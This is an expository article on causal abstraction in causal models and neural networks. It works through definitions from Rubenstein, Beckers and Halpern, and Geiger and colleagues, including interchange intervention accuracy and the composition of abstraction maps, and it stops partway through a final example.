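# Refinement, composition and cross-cutting relations among causal abstractions

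## Causal models, interventions and the maps between levels

A causal abstraction is a simple causal model of a system that agrees with a more detailed model of the same system about the effects of interventions. The usual example is a gas. A litre contains roughly 10²² molecules, too many to model individually in practice, but an engineer can correctly predict how heating affects pressure using only two variables, temperature and pressure. Not every coarse description works this well. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of total blood cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Some diet experiments found that raising total cholesterol made heart disease more likely, while others found that it made heart disease less likely. The total combines LDL and HDL cholesterol, which, according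 to the current consensus, have opposite effects on the heart. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no single effect on heart disease, because two diets can raise it equally but change the risk in opposite directions.

Rubenstein and colleagues used this contrast to define when two causal models are consistent with each other. Beckers and Halpern (2018) made the definition stricter in *Abstracting Causal Models*. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the theory to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, where the detailed model is the network and the simple one is a human-readable algorithm. This application is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into such algorithms.

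### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each that gives its value from the values of the others. Most presentations add outside inputs (the literature calls them exogenous variables), which the model takes as given and has no equations for. Rubenstein and colleagues use a room with two light bulbs and a window. B₁ is 1 if the first bulb is lit and 0 if it is dark, B₂ does the same for the second bulb, and L is 1 if there is light in the room:

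B₁ = E₁  B₂ = E₂  L = B₁ or B₂ or E₃

E₁ and E₂ stand for whatever decides whether each bulb is on, and E₃ for daylight through the window.

An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values, replacing their equations, and leaves every other equation unchanged. Unscrewing the first bulb replaces B₁ = E₁ with B₁ = 0. Suppose it is night and only the first bulb is on, so (E₁, E₂, E₃) = (1, 0, 0). Without an intervention, the model gives (B₁, B₂, L) = (1, 0, 1). With the first bulb unscrewed, it gives (0, 0, 0). Fixing L at 0 instead would leave B₁ at 1, because L does not appear in the equation for B₁. The equations therefore have a direction, from bulbs to light, that a table of the values that occur together would lack.

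The modeller also chooses which interventions to consider. In the room Rubenstein and colleagues describe, nobody can reach the light switch and there are no curtains, but the bulbs can be removed. Their list therefore has four entries: do nothing, remove the first bulb, remove the second, or remove both. The choice matters because a coarse model can be consistent with a detailed one for a short list of interventions but inconsistent for a longer one.

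### A neural network is a causal model

The causal equations of a neural network are known, whereas those for a gas or a patient are hypotheses. Each neuron's activation is a variable, and its equation is the arithmetic that the weights specify. Geiger, Lu and colleagues describe networks as "completely closed and controlled systems", in which the usual difficulty of causal inference, that some relevant quantities are unobserved, does not arise. Anyone with the weights can read any activation, overwrite it, and run the rest of the computation.

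Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, give a network small enough to work through by hand. It computes the logical AND of two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, by way of two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂  h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.50x₂  o = h₁ + h₂ − 1

The answer is True when o is above zero and False otherwise.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | o | Answer |
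|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | True |

All four answers are correct. An intervention works here as it did in the room. If we feed in (0, 1) and overwrite h₁ with 0.9, o becomes 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4, so the answer changes to True.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, do not use separate outside inputs. They treat the input neurons as ordinary variables with placeholder equations, so giving the network an input counts as an intervention on those neurons. The choice of convention does not affect anything below.

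### Two routes to the same place

Take a coarser model of the lit room, with two variables in place of three. A is 1 if at least one bulb is lit, and L is as before:

A = F  L = A or E₃

where the outside input F is 1 whenever E₁ or E₂ is. (Rubenstein and colleagues do not discuss this coarser room; it and the check that follows are a calculation from the definitions.) The three-variable model is now the low-level model and the two-variable one the high-level model, and two maps connect them.

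The abstraction map τ sends each state of the low-level model to a state of the high-level model. In the room example, τ sends (b₁, b₂, l) to (b₁ or b₂, l). The intervention map ω sends low-level interventions to the high-level interventions they count as. Fixing both bulbs dark counts as fixing A at 0, and fixing them in any of the other three combinations counts as fixing A at 1. Doing nothing at the low level counts as doing nothing at the high level.

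Beckers and Halpern explain consistency as a matter of two routes. Start with an intervention on the low-level model. On the first route, carry it out there, wait for the equations to settle, and translate the resulting state upwards with τ. On the second, translate the intervention upwards with ω and carry it out in the high-level model. The models are consistent if both routes end at the same high-level state, for every intervention under consideration:

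τ(low-level outcome under i) = high-level outcome under ω(i)

Rubenstein and colleagues state the condition for probability distributions over outcomes. The neural networks considered here are deterministic, so the relevant version compares single outcomes, once for each setting of the outside inputs. The outside inputs then also have to be translated between levels. In the room example, this translation maps (e₁, e₂, e₃) to (e₁ or e₂, e₃).

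We can check that the two models agree in a case where it is night, the first bulb is on, and someone removes both bulbs. In the low-level model the state becomes (0, 0, 0), which τ sends to (0, 0). In the high-level model F is 1, but the intervention overrides it and fixes A at 0, so L = (0 or 0) = 0 and the state is again (0, 0). By day the low-level model gives (0, 0, 1), which τ sends to (0, 1), and the high-level model gives (0, 1) directly. With five interventions (nothing, or one of the four ways of fixing both bulbs) and eight settings of the outside inputs, there are forty such comparisons. The two models agree in all of them because the equation for L uses b₁ and b₂ only in the combination "b₁ or b₂", which is exactly what A keeps.

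The two models are inconsistent if someone removes only the first bulb. Suppose that on one night both bulbs were on. Removing the first leaves the state (0, 1, 1), which τ sends to (1, 1). On another night only the first was on, and removing it leaves (0, 0, 0), which τ sends to (0, 0). In the high-level model, F is 1 and E₃ is 0 on both nights, so any high-level intervention produces the same outcome on both, and no choice of ω can give the two different outcomes needed. The high-level model is therefore consistent with the detailed one for interventions that fix both bulbs together, but not for the full list that Rubenstein and colleagues allow, which includes removing a single bulb.

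Beckers and Halpern meet the same problem in an election example. They merge 99 voters into three blocs and keep only each bloc's vote total. Interventions on the campaign's advertisements translate easily to the high-level model, but forcing the third voter to vote yes has no clear counterpart there. In practice, ω is often defined on only some of the low-level interventions.

### Partitions

The abstraction map in the room sends eight low-level states to four high-level ones. Seen from below, it sorts the eight states into four groups:

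- no bulb lit, room dark: (0, 0, 0)
- no bulb lit, room light: (0, 0, 1)
- some bulb lit, room dark: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0)
- some bulb lit, room light: (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1)

(The states in the third group arise only when someone intervenes on L, but they are still states of the model.) Such a sorting is called a partition, which is a division of a set into non-empty blocks so that every element lies in exactly one block. Every abstraction map partitions the low-level states on which it is defined, with two states in the same block when the map sends them to the same high-level state. The names of the high-level states are only labels, and the blocks show which low-level differences the high-level model leaves out.

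One partition is finer than another, and the other coarser, if each block of the first lies inside a block of the second. Sorting the room's states by how many bulbs are lit (none, one or two) and whether the room is light gives six blocks. This partition is finer than the one above because it splits each "some bulb lit" block in two and leaves the other blocks unchanged. Sorting by L alone gives a coarser partition with two blocks. Sometimes neither of two partitions is finer. For example, sorting by B₁ groups together states that sorting by B₂ separates, and vice versa.

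Any function on the states partitions them, including functions that ignore causally relevant differences. For example, total cholesterol is a function of LDL and HDL, and each block of its partition contains all the pairs with the same sum. Two pairs in the same block can have different effects on the heart. Beckers and Halpern warn more generally against replacing several variables by their sum if settings with equal sums have different consequences. The consistency condition rules out such partitions, relative to a list of interventions.

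### Interchange interventions

Setting h₁ to 0.9 in the AND network was a legitimate intervention, but it is hard to say what it corresponds to in an algorithm for AND, because no input makes h₁ that high. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that, for models such as neural networks, it may be more natural to consider only interventions that set values that arise in the model. The standard tool for testing algorithms against networks uses only such interventions.

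An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the activation of some component, then runs it on the base with that component held at the recorded value. The experimenter makes the same swap in the algorithm, on the variable that the component supposedly carries, and compares the network's output with the algorithm's. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the sum at some location, and then adds z.

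- Base (1, 2, 3), source (4, 5, 6): the stored sum in the source run is 4 + 5 = 9.
- Put 9 in place of the base run's 1 + 2, and the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12 where it would have given 6.

If the network also outputs 12 after the swap, this is weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it looks, because the output would also be 12 if the location stored y + z. The swap would then bring in 5 + 6 = 11, and the network would add the base's x = 1. A post on the Stanford AI Lab blog uses the same example with base (1, 3, 5), which does distinguish the two hypotheses, since the output is 14 if the location stores x + y and 12 if it stores y + z. A single swap can match the prediction by luck, so experimenters run many.

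Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of tested swaps after which network and algorithm give the same output. In its original form, from Geiger, Wu and colleagues, it runs over every ordered pair of inputs:

IIA = (number of base–source pairs on which the swapped outputs agree) ÷ (number of inputs)²

Large networks have too many pairs to test them all, so researchers sample. If the base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy at matching the algorithm's outputs, so only pairs with different inputs test anything more.

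How much that can be is visible in the AND network. The obvious algorithm has a variable V₁ that copies the first input, a variable V₂ that copies the second, and an output "V₁ and V₂". Align V₁ with h₁ and V₂ with h₂. Take (0, 1) as base and (1, 0) as source, and swap the first component:

- Algorithm: V₁ = 1 from the source, V₂ = 1 from the base, so the output is True.
- Network: h₁ = 0.45 from the source, h₂ = 0.50 from the base, so o = −0.05 and the output is False.

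Sixteen ordered pairs with two components to swap give 32 swaps. Recomputing them all from the table gives six disagreements, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%, which matches the figure Geiger, Wu and colleagues report. Four of the six disagreements have o = 0 exactly, and counting zero as True would have raised the IIA to 93.75%. The network is right on every input but does not implement this algorithm under this alignment. Each hidden neuron is slightly affected by the other's input, which doesn't make the answer wrong on ordinary inputs. But a swap can produce a combination of h₁ and h₂ that no input produces, and then this effect can change the answer. A single round of training on one of the failed swaps changed the weights enough that all 32 agreed, without changing any of the network's four ordinary answers.

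The map τ sends the h₁ values 0 and 0.05 to V₁ = 0, and 0.45 and 0.50 to V₁ = 1. It is undefined for values that no input produces, such as 0.9. The map ω sends "hold h₁ at its value on the source" to "hold V₁ at its value on the source". IIA is a graded version of the consistency condition that compares only outputs. The score applies to an algorithm paired with an alignment. A different algorithm, or the same one matched to other neurons, may score higher or lower on the same network, and more than one such pair may score perfectly.

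Three questions follow. The first is when a coarse model counts as a valid simplification of a finer one, for which the literature offers several definitions of varying strictness. The second is whether simplifying a valid simplification gives a model that is still valid with respect to the original. The third is what we can conclude about the algorithm a network runs when two valid simplifications of it do not nest, so that each ignores something the other keeps.

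## When a coarse model is a consistent simplification of a finer one

Anyone applying the two-route condition must choose a list of interventions and the map ω that translates them upwards. They must also either choose a probability distribution over the outside inputs or require agreement on every setting of those inputs. With enough freedom in these choices, almost any model can pass as a simplification of any other. Published definitions differ mainly in how much freedom they allow, and authors usually tightened them after finding a pair of models that satisfied the looser version but plainly should not have.

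### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues gave the loosest definition. A causal model with a distribution over its outside inputs yields a distribution over outcomes for each intervention. A high-level model H is an exact transformation of a low-level model L under τ if some map ω from L's listed interventions to H's satisfies, for every listed intervention i,

τ(distribution of L's outcomes under i) = distribution of H's outcomes under ω(i)

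The condition covers every intervention on the list, but only one distribution for each model.

The map ω also has to be surjective, so that every intervention on H's list translates at least one on L's list, and it has to preserve order. One intervention lies below another if the second fixes everything the first fixes, at the same values, and possibly more. For example, removing the first bulb lies below removing both. Rubenstein and colleagues show why the order condition is needed with the model X₁ = E₁, X₂ = E₂, X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + E₃, where E₁ is always 1. The high-level model keeps only the sum Y₁ = X₁ + X₂ and Y₂ = X₃. Fixing X₂ at 0 makes the sum 1, and fixing both X₁ and X₂ at 0 makes it 0. Without the order condition, ω could translate these interventions as "fix Y₁ at 1" and "fix Y₁ at 0", and all the distributions would match. The order condition rules this out because the second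 low-level intervention extends the first, but their translations fix Y₁ at different values.

Averages are a case where the definition works as intended. Take n causes and m effects, where each effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus noise, and suppose that each cause's weights, added up over all the effects, come to the same number a. If the only interventions fix all the causes together, all the effects together, or both, then a model of the two averages is an exact transformation:

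average effect = (an/m) × average cause + average noise

(Rubenstein and colleagues give the coefficient as a/m, but adding up the m equations gives an/m, as in Beckers and Halpern.) Total cholesterol fails this test because LDL and HDL affect the heart with different weights.

Beckers and Halpern found that the definition also admits pairs of unrelated models. For example, suppose the lit room and a model of a national economy each have only "do nothing" on their lists, and each has a distribution that gives probability 1 to a single setting of its outside inputs. The room then always ends in one state r, and the economy always ends in one state s. If τ sends every state of the room to s, the room's outcome translates to s with probability 1, which matches the economy's outcome, so the economy is an exact transformation of the room. Similarly, a map that sends every state of the economy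 to r makes the room an exact transformation of the economy.

### Uniform transformations

Their first repair was to require agreement for every low-level distribution. H is a uniform transformation of L under τ and ω if, for every distribution over L's outside inputs, there is one over H's that makes H an exact transformation of L. Beckers and Halpern prove that this amounts to the existence of a map τ_U from low-level to high-level outside inputs such that

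τ(L(u, i)) = H(τ_U(u), ω(i)) for every setting u and every listed intervention i

where L(u, i) is the state in which L ends, given outside inputs u and intervention i. The probabilities have dropped out, and what remains is the condition used to check the lit room. The proof considers distributions that put probability 1 on a single u.

Two small models, both from Beckers and Halpern, show what the change achieves. All their variables are 0 or 1.

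Linked: X₁ = U₁, X₂ = X₁
Unlinked: X₁ = U₁, X₂ = U₂

Let the unlinked model be the low-level one, let τ leave every state as it is, and let "do nothing" be the only listed intervention. This use of the two models is a calculation from the definitions. If U₁ and U₂ are always equal, the linked model is an exact transformation of the unlinked one, because both end in (0, 0) or (1, 1) with the same probabilities. It is not a uniform transformation, because with U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 0 the unlinked model ends in (1, 0), which the linked model never reaches without an intervention. So a correlation between outside inputs can be mistaken for a causal link under the definition of exact transformation, but not under the stricter definition of uniform transformation.

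Beckers and Halpern add that the unrelated pair, like the room and the economy, also fails to be uniform. This is a mistake for the maps they give. Let τ_U send every outside input of the room to the one under which the economy ends in s. Both sides of the equation then equal s for every u, so the economy is still a uniform transformation of the room. The later requirement that τ be surjective does exclude the pair.

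They also describe two faults that uniformity leaves in place. The first appears in the linked and unlinked models when the allowed interventions are changed. Suppose the linked model allows only interventions that fix X₁, at 0 or 1, and the unlinked model allows only those that fix X₁ and X₂ together, both at 0 or both at 1. Let τ leave states unchanged, and let ω translate "fix X₁ at 0" as "fix both at 0", and likewise for 1. After any of these interventions both models are in (0, 0) or both are in (1, 1), whatever the outside inputs, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other. Yet X₁ causes X₂ only in the linked model. The fault arises because ω is chosen independently of τ. Since τ leaves states unchanged, fixing X₁ in one model should count as fixing X₁ in the other.

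The other fault is that the "high-level" model can contain more detail than the low-level one. Any model can be enlarged by adding a variable X*, set by its own outside input, on which every other variable depends. When X* is 1 everything works as before, and when X* is 0 the equations can be anything at all. In the room example, X* could be a fuse, and the enlarged model could have daylight disappear whenever the fuse blows. Let τ add "X* = 1" to each state of the original model, and let ω leave interventions unchanged. The comparison never reaches a case where X* is 0, so the two routes always agree and the enlarged model is a uniform transformation of the original.

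### Deriving the intervention map from the abstraction map

Beckers and Halpern deal with both faults by requiring τ to be surjective and by deriving ω from τ. Fixing some low-level variables X at values x leaves a set of low-level states possible, namely those in which X = x. The intervention counts as fixing the high-level variables Y at y if τ sends this set onto exactly the high-level states in which Y = y:

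τ({low-level states with X = x}) = {high-level states with Y = y}

At most one high-level intervention fits. If none does, the low-level intervention has no translation and cannot be on the list. H is then a τ-abstraction of L if three conditions hold:

- τ is surjective, so every high-level state translates some low-level state.
- A surjective τ_U satisfies the two-route equation for every u and every listed i, with the derived ω.
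- H's list consists of exactly the translations of the interventions on L's list.

Surjectivity excludes the fuse, since no state of the original room translates to a state with X* = 0. It also excludes the room and the economy, unless the economy has only one state. In the linked and unlinked models, fixing X₁ at a value in one model must now correspond to fixing X₁ at the same value in the other. The linked model, taken as the low-level one, ends in (0, 0) when X₁ is fixed at 0 and in (1, 1) when X₁ is fixed at 1. With the same outside inputs, the unlinked model would need U₂ = 0 to match the first result and U₂ = 1 to match the second, so it cannot match both.

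Here is how the rule reads some interventions in the lit room, where τ sends (b₁, b₂, l) to (b₁ or b₂, l) and A is 1 if at least one bulb is lit:

- Fixing both bulbs dark leaves the high-level states (0, 0) and (0, 1) possible, so it counts as fixing A at 0.
- Fixing the first bulb lit leaves (1, 0) and (1, 1) possible, so it counts as fixing A at 1, even though the second bulb is untouched.
- Fixing the first bulb dark leaves all four high-level states possible, because the second bulb may or may not be lit. It therefore counts as doing nothing.

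The last reading is clearly wrong, because removing the only lit bulb at night makes the room dark. The rule depends on which high-level states remain possible after an intervention, but an intervention can change which state occurs while leaving them all possible. This matters little for a τ-abstraction, because the modeller can omit the removal of a single bulb from the list of interventions. With the five interventions checked earlier, the coarse room is a τ-abstraction of the detailed one.

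### Strong and constructive abstraction

Because the list of allowed interventions can be chosen freely, the definition still accepts bad pairs of models. Suppose both the linked and the unlinked model allow only the interventions that fix X₁ and X₂ together at equal values. The derived ω maps each of these interventions to itself, and both models end in the state that was fixed, so each is a τ-abstraction of the other. This too is a calculation from the definition. When every allowed intervention fixes every variable, no equation is used, so any two models with the same variables give the same results.

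Strong abstraction removes the choice of which interventions to list. H is a strong τ-abstraction of L if it is a τ-abstraction when L's list contains every low-level intervention that has a translation, and if these translations include every possible intervention on H. The condition covers all of these interventions under every setting of the outside inputs. The requirement on high-level interventions fails when the high-level variables constrain one another's values, as in Beckers and Halpern's example, where two variables count pixels in overlapping halves of a grid.

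Their OR example meets that requirement but fails anyway. The low-level model has three independent binary variables, X₁ = U₁, X₂ = U₂ and X₃ = U₃. The high-level model has two, Y₁ = W₁ and Y₂ = W₂, and

τ(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ or x₃, x₂ or x₃)

Every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart. For example, fixing X₁ and X₃ at 0 counts as fixing Y₁ at 0. Of the 27 low-level interventions (including doing nothing), 24 have a translation. The exceptions are fixing X₁ at 0, fixing X₂ at 0, and fixing both at 0, of which Beckers and Halpern list only the last. But fixing X₃ at 0 leaves all four high-level states possible, so it counts as doing nothing. Suppose the outside inputs are (0, 0, 1). With no intervention, the low-level model ends in (0, 0, 1), which τ maps to (1, 1). With X₃ fixed at 0, it ends in (0, 0, 0), which τ maps to (0, 0). The high-level model, with no intervention and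 the same outside inputs, would have to end in both states, so it cannot be a τ-abstraction. Beckers and Halpern restore τ-abstraction by allowing only interventions that hold X₃ at 0, in which case Y₁ equals X₁ and Y₂ equals X₂.

Another of their examples has the same structure. The low-level model describes a falling object by its velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model by its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing only the mass counts as doing nothing at the high level, because suitable velocities and heights can still produce any pair of energies. But it changes both energies whenever the object is moving and off the ground.

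Constructive abstraction adds a condition on τ. The low-level variables must divide into separate clusters, one for each high-level variable, plus possibly a remainder that the high-level model ignores, and the value of each high-level variable must depend only on its own cluster. The OR map also breaks this condition, because both high-level variables depend on X₃. Beckers and Halpern expected constructive abstraction to be the most useful notion in practice. They also conjectured that any strong τ-abstraction meeting "a few minor technical conditions" is constructive, but they did not prove this or specify the conditions.

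At least one such condition is necessary, as the following calculation from the definitions shows. Let C be a switch that determines which of two storage places, A and B, holds which of two bits:

C = U₀
A = U₁ and B = U₂ if C = 0
A = U₂ and B = U₁ if C = 1

The high-level model has Y₁ = U₁ and Y₂ = U₂, and τ reads each bit from wherever it is stored, so τ(c, a, b) is (a, b) if c = 0 and (b, a) if c = 1. Flipping the switch translates to doing nothing, and here it leaves the high-level state unchanged because the contents of A and B swap along with it. Fixing C at 1 and A at 0 translates to fixing Y₂ at 0, and the outcomes agree. Fixing A alone has no translation. Of the 27 low-level interventions, 21 have a translation, and together these translations cover all nine high-level interventions. The two routes agree for each of the 21 under every setting of the outside inputs. The high-level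 model is therefore a strong τ-abstraction, but it is not constructive, because Y₁ and Y₂ each depend on all of C, A and B.

This does not refute the conjecture, because the missing conditions might exclude the example. Requiring each variable to have its own outside input would exclude it, since A and B share theirs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* proves only the easier direction, that constructive abstractions are strong. It uses its own definition of strong abstraction, in which ω need not come from τ. It is unclear whether anyone has since settled the conjecture with suitable conditions.

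### Constructive abstraction from an alignment

Geiger and colleagues reach constructive abstraction more directly, and research on neural networks mostly uses their version. They start from an alignment, which sorts the low-level variables into non-overlapping cells. Each high-level variable has one non-empty cell, and a further cell, which may be empty, holds the variables to be ignored. Each high-level variable also has a map from the joint values of its cell onto its own values. Together these maps determine τ, which applies each of them to its cell. They also determine ω, but only for interventions that fix whole cells and leave the ignored variables alone. H is a constructive abstraction of L under the alignment if, for every such intervention i,

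τ(solutions of L under i) = solutions of H under ω(i)

A model's solutions are the states that satisfy all its equations. An acyclic model has exactly one solution, but the definition also covers models with feedback loops, which may have several or none. Setting outside inputs counts as an intervention, so the definition needs no separate condition on them.

In effect, if the map treats two settings of a cell as the same value, they must have the same consequences for everything else in the high-level model. The coarse room meets this condition, with one cell for the two bulbs and one for the light. The outside inputs also need cells, and E₁ and E₂ share one. Under Beckers and Halpern's rule, however, the coarse room is not even a strong abstraction, because removing one bulb counts as doing nothing. Geiger and colleagues never compare that intervention, since it fixes only half of a cell.

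They also allow the cell maps to be partial, where Beckers and Halpern require total ones. This makes a large difference for networks. In the AND network, setting h₁ to 2 makes the answer True even when the second input is 0. The algorithm answers False for that input, whether V₁ is 0 or 1. A total map has to assign 2 to one of V₁'s values, so no total map could make the algorithm an abstraction of the network. A partial map can leave out 2 and every other activation that no input produces. The resulting claim is weaker, because it doesn't cover what the network does when someone sets an activation to one of the excluded values.

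In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) use the same kind of clustering to construct a high-level model from data when the low-level one is unknown. In their example, a study of restaurant meals and body mass index, they merge carbohydrates, fat and protein into calories and drop the restaurant. They require that no causal path between two variables in a cluster pass through a variable outside it, because such a path would create a loop in the high-level model. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* has a version of constructive abstraction close to that of Geiger and colleagues, and adds a stricter one that applies to individual mechanisms.

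### Interventions on ignored variables

The two approaches differ most sharply over the variables that the high-level model leaves out. Consider a chain in which X determines M and M determines Y:

X = U, M = X, Y = M

Dropping M leaves the high-level model X = U, Y = X. The map τ sends (x, m, y) to (x, y). Under Beckers and Halpern's rule, fixing M at any value counts as doing nothing, because every combination of X and Y remains possible. Likewise, fixing X and M together counts as fixing only X. The table, worked out from the definitions, shows the results when U = 1.

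| Low-level intervention | Resulting (X, Y) | Counts as, under Beckers and Halpern's rule | High-level prediction | Compared by Geiger and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | None | (1, 1) | Yes |
| X = 0 | (0, 0) | X = 0 | (0, 0) | Yes |
| Y = 0 | (1, 0) | Y = 0 | (1, 0) | Yes |
| M = 0 | (1, 0) | None | (1, 1) | No |
| X = 0, M = 1 | (0, 1) | X = 0 | (0, 0) | No |

Changing the high-level equations would not help, because fixing M at 0 and fixing it at 1 both count as no intervention in the high-level model, yet they give Y different values under the same outside inputs. The high-level model can match only one of those values. So the definition as printed lets a constructive abstraction ignore a variable only if fixing that variable never affects what the abstraction keeps. Geiger and colleagues exclude the last two interventions in the table from the comparison, and under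 their definition the chain without M is a constructive abstraction of the full chain.

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) repeat the rule in substance, again requiring a constructive abstraction to cover every intervention that has a translation. They note that some low-level interventions fix only part of a high-level variable, and that the lists of interventions exist to exclude these. But the largest list excludes only interventions with no translation, and fixing M has one, so it stays on the list.

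Beckers and Halpern probably did not intend this, because they describe all three of Rubenstein and colleagues' applications as constructive abstractions, and two of these fail under the printed rule. One is the model of averages. With at least two causes, fixing a single cause still leaves the average free to take any value, so the rule counts the intervention as doing nothing, although it generally changes the average. The other is dropping variables. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a variable that affects nothing else can always be dropped, even if some interventions fix it, and that a variable that does affect others, like M, can be dropped provided that no listed intervention fixes it. The printed rule accommodates only the first theorem, whereas leaving out interventions on ignored variables, as Geiger and colleagues do, accommodates both.

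The choice matters a great deal for neural networks, because a readable algorithm usually has a handful of variables while the network has thousands of neurons, many of which affect the output. Geiger and colleagues give a small network that computes the larger of two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂, from three hidden neurons. The first holds the larger of x₁ − x₂ and 0, the second holds the larger of x₂ − x₁ and 0, and the third holds x₁ + x₂. The output is half their sum. For the inputs 5 and 3, the neurons hold 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. Under their definition, dropping the third neuron gives a valid abstraction, in which the output takes x₁ + x₂ directly from the inputs. Under the printed rule, the abstraction is not valid, because fixing the third neuron at 0 counts as no intervention but changes the output from 5 to 1.

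The drawback of the more permissive definition is that if a high-level model ignores a neuron, we can't infer from the model's validity what happens when someone changes that neuron. The definition also allows cross-cutting abstractions that ignore different parts of the same mechanism. If one abstraction correctly shows M affecting Y, the printed rule doesn't let another abstraction keep Y and ignore M, but the definition of Geiger and colleagues allows both to be valid.

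### Near misses

All of these definitions either hold or fail, and a trained network rarely satisfies any of them exactly. Beckers and colleagues therefore measure the distance between the high-level states that the two routes produce. They take the largest distance over all outside inputs and listed interventions, using whichever τ_U makes it smallest. When the result is zero, the definition reduces to τ-abstraction. Geiger and colleagues let the researcher choose the distance, a distribution over interventions, and a statistic such as the mean.

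The average error and the worst-case error can differ considerably. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, the low-level model adds two whole numbers, the high-level model adds multiples of ten, and τ rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 17 and 25, the low-level sum is 42, which rounds down to 40, while the high-level model adds 10 and 20 to get 30. The two disagree by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, and otherwise they agree. If all pairs are equally likely, the average error is 4.5, but the worst-case error is 10. Interchange intervention accuracy is also an average, with each swap scored as a match or a mismatch, so it can be high even if every swap of some type fails, provided that type is rare among the pairs tested.

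## How abstraction maps compose and decompose

If a middle model is a valid simplification of a detailed one, and a simpler model is a valid simplification of the middle one, then under most of the definitions above the simplest model is also a valid simplification of the detailed one. The proof takes a few lines. This may not hold under Beckers and Halpern's strong abstraction, because mapping the detailed model directly to the simplest one brings in low-level interventions that the two separate steps don't cover.

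### Chaining two valid steps

Call the detailed model L, the middle one M and the simplest one H. Let τ₁ and ω₁ translate states and interventions from L to M, and let τ₂ and ω₂ do the same from M to H. The composite maps apply the first step and then the second, so a state s of L goes to τ₂(τ₁(s)) and an intervention i goes to ω₂(ω₁(i)). Rubenstein and colleagues prove that if both steps are exact transformations, then so is the composite. For every intervention i on L's list,

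τ₂(τ₁(distribution of L's outcomes under i))
= τ₂(distribution of M's outcomes under ω₁(i))
= distribution of H's outcomes under ω₂(ω₁(i))

The first equality holds because M is an exact transformation of L, and the second because H is an exact transformation of M. The composite intervention map is also surjective and order-preserving, since both ω₁ and ω₂ are.

Beckers and Halpern state the same result for uniform transformations, where single outcomes replace distributions. If t₁ and t₂ are the maps that translate outside inputs at the two steps, then for every setting u and every listed i

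τ₂(τ₁(L(u, i))) = τ₂(M(t₁(u), ω₁(i))) = H(t₂(t₁(u)), ω₂(ω₁(i)))

(In the usual notation, their theorem as printed composes the maps in the wrong order, applying the map from middle to top before the map from bottom to middle. The result holds once the order is corrected.)

Composition simplifies proofs. For example, Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a modeller may drop one variable that affects nothing else, then repeat the step to cover any number of such variables.

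The argument uses M twice, as the result of the first step and the start of the second. M must be the same model both times, with the same equations, the same list of interventions and, for exact transformations, the same distribution over outside inputs. The linked and unlinked models from the previous section are an example of how the argument can fail if the distributions differ. Suppose "do nothing" is the only listed intervention and all maps leave states unchanged. The unlinked model with two independent fair coins as its outside inputs is an exact transformation of itself. If its coins instead always agree, the linked model is an exact transformation of it. Chaining these two facts would make the linked model an exact transformation of the unlinked model with independent coins. But the latter ends in (1, 0) a quarter of the time, and the linked model never does. The argument fails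 because M, the unlinked model, has independent coins in the first step and matching coins in the second.

A mismatch between lists causes a different problem. Suppose we refine the three-variable model of the lit room by adding a filament to each bulb, so that breaking the first filament counts as removing the first bulb. The three-variable model predicts the effect correctly, but the coarser model of the room, which represents only whether any bulb is lit, has no intervention that corresponds to removing one bulb. The composite is therefore valid only for filament interventions that both steps can translate, such as breaking both filaments. Geiger and colleagues allow for this by letting τ and ω be partial, and they note that exact transformations compose whenever the composite maps are defined.

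The two steps can also be of different kinds. Geiger and colleagues describe a small model that computes the AND of two bits, x₁ and x₂, but whose two hidden variables hold the pair rotated by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂  y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Neither hidden variable holds either bit on its own. A first step rotates the pair back, which gives an equivalent model whose hidden values are x₁ and x₂. A second step matches these to the variables V₁ and V₂ of the obvious algorithm for AND. Fixing V₁ at 0 corresponds to an operation on the original model that computes y₁ and y₂, rotates them back, sets the first coordinate to 0, and rotates the result forward again. On the input (1, 1), this operation changes the hidden values from (1.28, 0.60) to (0.34, 0.94), which are the values that the input (0, 1) produces. The output therefore changes from 1 to 0, as the algorithm predicts. The composite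 is an exact transformation of the original model but not a constructive abstraction of it, because V₁ and V₂ each depend on both y₁ and y₂.

### Where the chain breaks

Beckers and Halpern derive the intervention map ω from the state map τ, so for their definitions we also have to check that the derived maps compose. They do wherever both steps are defined. If τ₁ maps the states that intervention i leaves possible in L onto those that j leaves possible in M, and τ₂ maps these onto the states that k leaves possible in H, then the composite of τ₁ and τ₂ maps the states that i leaves possible onto those that k leaves possible. The intervention map derived from the composite therefore also sends i to k, so τ-abstractions compose when their intervention lists match.

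But the composite map can also translate interventions that the first step could not. With τ-abstraction this does no harm, because the modeller can leave the extra interventions off the list. Strong abstraction requires every translatable intervention to be on the list, and then the composite can fail even though both steps succeed. Here is a small case, with binary X₁, X₂ and Z:

L: X₁ = U, X₂ = X₁
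M: W = (U, U)
H: Z = U

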